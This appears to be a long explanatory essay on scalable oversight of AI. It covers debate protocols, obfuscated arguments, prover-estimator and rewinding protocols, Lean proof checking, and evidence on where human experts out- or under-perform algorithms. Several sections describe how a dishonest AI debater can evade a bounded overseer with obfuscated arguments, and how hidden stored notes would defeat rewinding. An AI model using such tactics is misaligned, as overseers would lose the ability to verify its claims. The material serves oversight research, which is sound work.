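Many questions in oversight have short proofs for only one of the two possible answers. Someone can show that a contract contains a loophole by pointing to the clause, but showing that it contains none requires checking every clause and every way the clauses might combine.

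### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to handle questions of the second kind. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice had a reason to mention the passport, so the judge did not have to think of it.

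In the mathematical version, the judge is an efficient algorithm that reads the transcript and picks the winner. With one statement from one system, the judge can settle questions in NP. With a reply from an opponent, it can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every reply?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions it can settle. If the number of rounds may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and many questions that seem far harder, such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

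Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After ten halvings she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 1,001 is prime, and the judge tests it and finds it false (1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13). The judge has done a few additions and one primality test instead of about a thousand tests. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, whereas testing every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

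The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the false count. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion, and no physical computer could finish it for 2²⁰⁰⁰. They present the theorem as an analogy. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether that is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

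They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This judge lacked information rather than computing power, so the experiment does not test the case the hardcore lemma describes.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

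Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They had found rules that stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but none against what they called an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Fast tests show without finding its factors that it is not prime. The honest debater cites such a test and gives a two-step proof: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and also argues in two steps, picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

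One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges, roughly a thousand times. The honest debater can reply only that one of the steps is wrong, and the dishonest debater can make the same reply to the honest proof.

If the debate continues into smaller ranges, the judge ends up checking a claim that a particular range contains no factor, which is almost always true. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and may contain one false step. Checking 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false step if there is one. A judge who started at a 50% chance that the argument is flawed should lower it only to 49.5% after 20 clean checks. A 95% chance of finding the flaw requires 950 checks. The dishonest debater has in effect replaced an easy question,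 on which the judge could have had a signal, with the question of where the flaw is, on which nobody has a signal.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof about the test, so that failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been using, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, because as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of them.

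In their method, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments did not look very different. Each already contained around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of individual claims to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

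They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by a human-understandable argument, even an enormous one. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. In complexity terms, the class of questions that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to *MA*, the class of questions whose yes answers have a proof that an efficient checker can verify with the help of coin tosses. MA is a slight extension of NP, so debate between bounded debaters helps the judge little more than a single system offering proofs would.

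This leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check step by step. They allowed exceptions for arguments small enough that a random search would find a flaw, and for arguments robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws.

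### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to write out the whole argument. In *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, Alice does this in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might call for a human judgement on whether each study has clear methodological flaws. Alice predicts all of these judgements, and the judge makes only the one that Bob disputes.

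The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even if the other side uses far more. Bob can find any flaw because every step is written out and he can check them all. The protocol can therefore handle a proof in which every step matters.

The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system may have learned a shortcut from a vast amount of training data, and an argument that a person could judge step by step might be too long for any system to write. Alice could instead write a summary and expand only the part that Bob disputes, but Bob would then have to know which claim in the summary was false, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

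Bob could try to expose Alice by asking her about a problem he already knows the answer to. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she pretends to know them, he can prove her wrong. But Bob can't always make a problem with a known solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a counterexample based on proof-of-work puzzles, which ask for an input that makes a cryptographic function give a required output, and for which even one solved example is hard to produce.

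### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *prover-estimator debate*, which dates from 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and commits to whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses in the same proportion if she is wrong. The rounds continue until a person settles a single small claim.

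Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten parts and claims that each contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% probability of being true, and these estimates together imply that the number is not prime. If Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She can profit only if she knows something about where the factor is.

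The proof that an honest Bob can always do this uses the ideas behind the regularity lemma. The tests Alice can run replace the class C, and Bob's probabilities only have to pass all of those tests. The same fact that lets a wrong system get past a limited overseer lets an honest estimator here hold out against a dishonest prover of similar power.

The construction of Bob needs the true answers, as the lemma's algorithm does, so training would have to find him some other way. Bob's size also grows by a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

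Bob can defeat an honest Alice's sound argument by being slightly doubtful about each of many sub-claims, so the protocol guarantees her success only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion requires all of q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q, because changing the answer to one randomly chosen sub-claim changes each answer with probability 1/q but always overturns the conclusion.

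Stability protects the protocol's usefulness but is not needed for its safety. Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to reject unstable arguments when people make the underlying judgements, because those judgements are imprecise. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a single debate may reach the wrong outcome.

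### Sampling an argument that can absorb errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol. Alice again splits her claim and states an answer for each part. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

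Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published studies support some conclusion, and Alice asserts that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are false. Bob can check assertions at random without knowing which are false. The table gives the number of checks he needs for a 95% chance of finding a false one, if a judge can settle each assertion directly.

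| Argument | Assertions | Fewest that must be false if the conclusion is | Chance that one check finds a false one | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in which all steps must hold | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 950 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 80 in favour | 80 | 31 | 39% | 6 |

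Li and colleagues measure sensitivity using *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to the stability condition in the earlier protocol. In the third row it is about 4, matching the one-in-four chance of finding a false assertion. If settling each study requires its own debate, and so on for three levels, one run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it, whereas the full tree has 99³ parts, nearly a million.

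This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. It works for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the human judge only as a source of answers to queries. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels and its final questions are all different, a checker that is right 95% of the time must ask at least 0.9ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 that is 58. The bound makes precise the exception that Barnes and Christiano allowed for robust arguments. To widen that exception, a protocol would have to exploit something about how people reach their judgements.

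### Doing without a truthful debater

Debate requires that one of the two systems argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that an overseer may have no system it can rely on to do so, and that the two systems may differ in ability. They study protocols with a single untrusted prover.

Adi Shamir had already proved in 1992 that one all-powerful prover, answering random questions, can convince an efficient checker of any true answer to a question in PSPACE, and that a false answer almost certainly fails. But his proof needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, so it does not apply when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement or the contents of the web. The debate theorem does apply there. Later work showed that no single-prover protocol can handle every such computation, because if the result depends on every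 one of many unpredictable answers from the black box, the checker has to look at all of them.

Chen and colleagues found two cases that a single prover can handle. In one, the black box is a polynomial of low degree. Different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so a false version is easy to notice. In the other, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a small share ε of the black box's answers change. A false result therefore requires more than a share ε of the answers to be false. With ε = 1%, about 300 random checks by a human have a 95% chance of finding a false answer, whether the computation relies on ten thousand judgements or ten million. The rest of the protocol makes sure that the result follows from the answers the prover has committed to.

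Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues begin with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question, which would guard against occasional mistakes. But if three people judge each of 500 passages, changing two of the 1,500 answers is enough to approve a contract with one bad passage. Finding those two answers by random checks would take more work than reading the whole contract.

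*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) made the robust case more efficient by using a power that an overseer has over an AI system but not over a person. The overseer can save the system's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system doesn't remember its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit it. This puts the system in the same position as someone who wrote down all the answers beforehand.

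This protocol needs no truthful prover and no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage because recent AI results have put some cryptographic assumptions in doubt. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not restore.

In their experiment, the black box was a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. They tried computations that consulted it between 256 and 67 million times. The checker typically needed only about 76 consultations to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. So few were enough only because the computations were very robust. Random checks reach that error rate in 76 consultations only if about 30% of the answers must be false whenever the result is false. If that share were 1% (ε = 1%), the checker would need about 2,800.

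All these protocols also rely on the person who settles the last step being right, or at least wrong only in scattered cases.

### Mathematics that a computer checks

Checking only a sample of steps is a poor way to verify a mathematical proof, since one false step can ruin it. Mathematicians can instead write the proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining debate, for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, with formal proof, for mathematical claims. They have in mind Lean, which is both a formal language and a program that checks proofs.

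The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show both what formal proof checking offers and what it leaves to people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

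The withdrawals are weak evidence that the code made a difference. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the error was more likely than not to fall among those manuscripts even if the code made no difference. The better reason for confidence in a formal proof is that a program has checked every step.

That program can be far weaker than the system that found the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, runs to 13 million lines of Lean. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it at home, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. The check did not require anyone to read the proof or the author to like its method, which differs from the one the author had been formalising (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). The theorem is within the limit that Barnes and Christiano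 described, because the system that wrote the proof also had the resources to verify it, but that limit now includes proofs too long for any person to read.

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless in one respect, because the checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass and the reader would wrongly think the intended theorem had been proved.

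Code can also be correct but prove something other than the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The main theorem of one of these papers is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. An overseer who accepted every paper with working code would therefore be relying on an unchecked argument for about one main theorem in eight.

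Some formal statements are much harder to read than others. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, because Lean's main library already contains the definitions it needs and experts have checked them. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community had announced "full confidence" in a proof that appeared in November 2026.

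At the other extreme is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom Math produced a checked proof of it in October. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that fix the statement's meaning. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the classification false, and then no proof would have passed. When a statement stays true despite a wrong definition, a proof doesn't reveal the error, and an overseer has to read the definitions.

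## The view that people are not a bounded class in the lemma's sense

The class C may not be a fair model of a person. One way to test this is to look for inputs that a class can't tell apart and see whether people can. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) did this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They let C be a class of algorithms, found groups of inputs that no algorithm in C could tell apart, and checked whether human experts still saw a difference. They wanted to combine human and machine predictions, not study oversight, but their method directly measures whether a person has a signal where a given class has none.

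### Groups that look the same to every algorithm

The method uses *covariance*, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and zero when they are unrelated. Alur and colleagues call a group of inputs indistinguishable for C if, within the group, the output of every algorithm in C has a covariance with the truth g of at most ε in absolute value. The level sets of a multicalibrated predictor are indistinguishable in this sense, up to a factor of two in the tolerance.

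Now suppose an expert gives an opinion h, a number between 0 and 1, on every input in such a group. Fit the best straight line from the expert's opinions to the true answers, which is a simple linear regression. The theorem is that, for every algorithm c in C,

error of the regression ≤ error of c + 2ε − 4 Cov(g, h)²

where each error is the mean squared error within the group. The expert may be less accurate than the algorithms overall. All that matters is whether the opinions and the answers vary together inside the group.

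An algorithm's mean squared error is Var(g) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(g, c), plus the squared difference between the average answer and the algorithm's average output. Only the covariance term can bring the total below Var(g), and the covariance is at most ε, so every algorithm's error is at least Var(g) − 2ε. The regression's error is Var(g) − Cov(g, h)²/Var(h). Since h lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the regression's error is at least 4 Cov(g, h)² below Var(g).

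In the running example, the algorithms have no signal on the 400 inputs at 0.5. Suppose an expert answers yes to half of them and is right on 60%. The covariance is 0.05, and the squared error falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, but the share of right answers rises from 50% to 60%. An expert who is wrong on 60% of the inputs has a covariance of −0.05 and is just as useful, because the fitted line then slopes downward. Fitting the line requires true answers for inputs in the group.

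### Radiologists and eight algorithms

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Eight algorithms from a public competition's leaderboard and eight radiologists had each classified the images. The majority vote of five of the radiologists was taken as the correct answer, and the other three were compared with the algorithms. Over all 500 images, the three radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

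All eight algorithms classified the same 148 images as diseased. The published rates imply that, by the five radiologists' vote, 106 of these patients had the disease and 42 did not. The hardcore region for the eight algorithms within this group therefore consists of the 42 healthy patients and an equal weight of diseased ones, for a total weight of 84, and every algorithm is right on exactly half of it.

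| Reader | Diseased patients recognised | Healthy patients recognised | Right on all 148 | Right on the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 100% | 0% | 71.6% | 50% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 72.3% | 63% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 60% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 72.3% | 56% |

All three radiologists had a signal where the algorithms had none, although with only 42 healthy patients the figures are rough. The signal hardly changes the number of right answers. Radiologist 1 was right about 107 of the 148 patients, and calling everybody diseased would be right about 106. The signal is more useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Among the 35 patients whom radiologist 1 called healthy, 49% had the disease, against 79% of the other 113. A doctor who treats only when the probability of disease is above 60% would treat all 148 patients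 based on the algorithms alone, but would not treat those 35 after hearing from radiologist 1.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the algorithms lacked. They must have read the images by a rule that none of the eight algorithms followed, and eight algorithms are a very small class. Part of the advantage may also come from the labels, since radiologists with the same training could agree with five colleagues for reasons unrelated to the patient's lungs.

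A second study used a much larger class. Participants looked at photographs of groups that had just attempted an escape room and predicted whether each group had succeeded. C contained every decision tree of depth up to five over 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their spread of ages. A predictor built to be approximately multicalibrated for this class was right on 72.2% of the photographs. The four participant groups had seen between zero and twelve solved examples, and the best of them was right on 67.3%. Yet within every level set of the predictor, the predictions of all four participant groups still correlated with the outcome, so the participants were using information that no tree in the class could extract from the features.

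### Newer evidence from breast screening

The X-ray algorithms are old. The competition's dataset dates from 2019, and the eight models come from a 2021 study. Researchers have tested AI far more on mammograms, and the evidence there suggests that people and AI each miss things the other finds.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) covers 249,402 Danish screenings and uses two years of follow-up, instead of a vote, to establish who had cancer. With the AI's threshold set to match the sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each image, the AI found 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers and the first readers found 1,291, but the two sets differed. The AI found 126 of the cancers that came to light only after a clear screening result, and the first readers found 39. The AI found 1,166 of the cancers that the screening programme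 had caught, and the first readers found 1,252. The second comparison favours the radiologists, because a cancer counts as caught only if radiologists called the woman back.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported arm and 73.8% in the other, and both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference could be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical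 reasoning, adds that reading workload fell by 44%.

So by 2021–22, when the trial enrolled participants, AI already had a signal that two radiologists together lacked. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists added anything to the AI. The X-ray study measured the advantage against eight particular algorithms, and someone would have to repeat the measurement for each stronger class.

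### Information that the input leaves out

The lemma most clearly does not apply to a person who knows something that is not in x. A doctor can talk to the patient, and an overseer may know what a client wants even though nobody typed it into the system.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) introduces a statistical test for this. It pairs patients with the most similar records, then repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair at random. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors must be using information that the records don't contain. The paper applies the test to emergency-room decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score, calculated from nine facts about the patient, was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that their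 decisions contained information missing from the score.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for where the information lay using 2,893 such patients. At most values of the risk score, the doctors' decisions still predicted which patients with that score would have a bad outcome. Finding the patients who benefit from a doctor's opinion was much harder. The nine facts divide the patients into 669 groups with identical records, most containing only a handful of people. Grouping patients whom shallow decision trees cannot distinguish reduces more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics to seven groups, which are large enough to study.

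Where an expert has a signal and C has none, the expert may have extra information, follow a rule that C doesn't contain, or both. The same paper points out that the choice of C can separate these explanations. If C contains every rule that a person could carry out in the time available, any remaining signal must come from information outside the input. The objection is therefore strong when the overseer has such information, for example from meeting the patient, and weak when the overseer and the system are both reading the same proof.

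### A class that changes

The lemma fixes a class C and then gives a hardcore region for it, but people learn, look things up and consult one another. Consulting is the easiest to accommodate, because the lemma's enlarged class already covers pooled verdicts. Learning and looking things up replace C with a different class.

The new class isn't always better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half of them also had research questions written by the model to guide them. They were right on 74% of the questions without the guidance and 73% with it, about what they would have scored by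 accepting every answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, but it rose more when the answer was right, so the research did carry some signal.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people were right less often the longer they talked to the model, and most often when they didn't consult it. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The strategy raises accuracy, but an overseer who follows it accepts everything the system produces inside the hardcore region. As systems improve and the overseer knows fewer of the answers, the overseer ends up accepting everything.

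Skills can also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, an overseer's class can shrink because of the system they oversee.

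### Worse than chance

The lemma puts an upper bound on judges' accuracy inside the region, and for most classes in the theory this implies a lower bound too. If C contains a rule, it usually also contains the rule that gives the opposite verdicts, since reversing an output takes one extra step in a circuit. The two rules' accuracies add up to 100%, so if neither can exceed 51% on the region, neither can fall below 49%.

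For any given person, there may be no one who gives the opposite answers. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of faces, one a real photograph and the other an artificial image, and asked which was artificial. People with ordinary ability chose correctly 42% of the time. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, managed 54%, which was not reliably better than chance. Because one of the two faces was always artificial, a general habit of calling faces real can't explain the result. One proposed explanation is that image generators produce faces close to the average, which people find familiar and therefore believable, so the cue they rely on leads them to the wrong answer.

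For a spot check, this is worse than having no signal. An overseer who is right 42% of the time accepts 42% of the answers from a system that is always right and 58% from one that is always wrong. After 200 checks of each, the wrong system will almost certainly have the better record, and a larger sample only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong system. Voting doesn't help. If 101 people each choose correctly 42% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 5% of the time. The boosting algorithms behind the hardcore lemma can use such judges by reversing their verdicts, but they know which verdicts to reverse only because they have the true answers.

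Reversing the verdicts gives an edge of 0.08, and by the earlier formula about 106 questions with known answers are enough to show whether the judgement is right more or less often than chance. Known answers are easy to get for faces, because the experimenters know which images they generated. Perhaps nobody knows the answers to that many questions about the safety of an AI system.

Training removed the bias without giving most people any skill. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing new groups of participants the typical flaws in artificial faces and letting them practise with feedback. The ordinary group then scored 48% and the super-recognisers 64%. So ordinary people went from being misled to guessing, which is the condition the lemma describes. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), an experiment with 184 people, a short training session gave an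 advantage of only about three percentage points and made participants worse at recognising real faces.

People's errors can also lean towards whatever a system suggests. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. But a rule in C that depends on x alone can't respond to a suggestion at all.

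### Questions without an agreed answer

Some judgements that matter for AI supervision, such as which of two research directions is more important, may lack the truth g that the lemma needs. A common substitute is to define the truth as a panel's verdict, as in the X-ray study.

No hardcore region can exist for a class that contains all five radiologists. The label is their majority vote, so at least three of them agree with it on every image. On any set of images, then, the five agree with the label at least 60% of the time on average, and at least one of them has an edge of 0.1 or more. As with the three judges whose majority vote was never wrong, the enlarged class contains the truth by construction.

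Labels from a vote can therefore show that reviewers disagree, but not which questions they are all guessing on. Finding those questions requires answers from a source other than the reviewers, such as the two years of follow-up in the Danish study. Where no such answers could exist even in principle, the theorem doesn't apply, and the dispute is about values or definitions.

### Putting numbers on a person

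Even for questions with a definite answer, nobody knows which numbers to put into the lemma when the overseer is a person. The lemma trades circuit size for accuracy at a known rate, but people have no agreed size.

If one hour of a reviewer's work counts as one judge, the 1,900 judges behind the earlier 60% ceiling amount to about a working year, and the 190,000 behind the 51% ceiling to about a hundred working years. Nobody can try every way of pooling that much work, and the hour is an arbitrary unit. A theorem with these constants can show that hardcore regions are possible for people, but not how large a given reviewer's region is.

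One alternative is to drop the class and model only the errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that a person is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without assuming which ones. It proposes a debate in which the challenger may overrule the person's answers on any set of questions up to that size. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim wins only if its argument survives every such change. The protocol needs no theory of how people think, but it does need a value for ε. One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. The reply suggested paying for more careful answers where possible, or raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method sets ε by what the protocol can tolerate, so it doesn't measure how often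 people are wrong.

### A smaller region, or one in a different place

These differences show that a hardcore region for one class need not be a hardcore region for people, but people could still have one of their own. We can treat everything an overseer knows as the input and everything they can currently do with it as the class. The lemma then applies again, and if the truth is still hard for this larger class, there is a new hardcore region.

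The X-ray study shows how little the region can shrink. For the eight algorithms, it has a weight of 84 among the 148 patients. Radiologist 1, who was 63% accurate on that region, called 113 patients diseased, of whom 24 were healthy, and 35 patients healthy, of whom 17 were diseased. Adding this radiologist to the class gives a new region, whose weight is found by doubling the number of patients with the less common true status in each group, which gives 48 + 34 = 82. The total falls by only 2, but the weight on the 35 patients whom the radiologist called healthy rises from about 25 to 34, and the weight on the other 113 falls from about 59 to 48. Adding radiologist 2 instead leaves the weight at 84, and adding radiologist 3 brings it to 82. Using all three opinions together might shrink it further.

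A more capable system may also have information that the overseer lacks, even when both look at the same input. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes neural networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do better than chance. An earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million photographs, could tell a random man's photograph from a random woman's 97% of the time when shown one of each. As far as experiments have found, nearly the whole set of photographs is a hardcore region for ophthalmologists. They could still check the network against the patients' records, so this region does not harm oversight.

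The theorem of Alur, Raghavan and Shah still applies if the expert isn't human and the class isn't a set of algorithms, so the class C can be everything the available overseers can do, and h can be the system's answer. In any group of questions that look alike to all the overseers, a simple regression on the system's answers beats every overseer whenever those answers and the truth vary together by more than the tolerance allows. This holds even if the system is reliably wrong. But the overseers need true answers from inside the group to find out whether the system's answers and the truth vary together, and in which direction.

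## Whether the overseer can find the region, and whether it is led there

Reliably answering a question inside a hardcore region may take a specialist, a long investigation or years of follow-up. An overseer who knew which questions belonged to the region could save that effort for them and rely on ordinary judgement elsewhere. In the running example of 1,000 questions, the overseer can easily find most of the region but cannot find the rest.

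### The part that a predictor reveals

The region in that example has a total weight of 460. The 400 questions at probability 0.5 account for 400 of it, and anyone with the predictor can list them without knowing any of the answers. The remaining 60 lies among the 600 questions at 0.95, all of which the predictor assigns the same probability.

An overseer can calculate from the predictor's output how likely a question is to belong to the region. If the output is v, the chance is 2 min(v, 1 − v). Suppose the system answers yes whenever p is at least 0.5, and the overseer pays a specialist to settle some of the questions. The table gives the expected number of mistakes.

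| Probability given to the question | Share of the group in the region | Mistakes found per 100 specialist answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1 |

An overseer who asks a specialist about 100 of the 1,000 questions should find about 23 mistakes if the questions are chosen at random, and about 50 if they all come from the 0.5 group. Having the specialist answer every question in that group would remove 200 of the system's 230 mistakes. The overseer's own verdicts can't replace the specialist's answers, because the overseer is right on only half of the group.

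To get the list, the overseer would have to run a multicalibrated predictor as a tool, since at a tolerance of ε = 0.001 the predictor may combine on the order of a million judges from C. The 2024 theorem of Casacuberta and colleagues also exempts level sets below a chosen size γ, which together make up at most about γ/ε of all inputs, ignoring a constant factor. With γ = 0.00001, that is about 1%. The overseer can recognise these questions because the predictor rarely assigns their probabilities, and can treat them as unsettled.

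### The part that no rule in C can pick out

Suppose a rule c selected exactly the 30 questions in the 0.95 group whose answer is no, along with 30 whose answer is yes. To run the multicalibration test on this rule, we add up g(x) − 0.95 over the selected questions and divide by the size of the group:

30 × (0 − 0.95) + 30 × (1 − 0.95) = −28.5 + 1.5 = −27

−27 / 600 = −0.045

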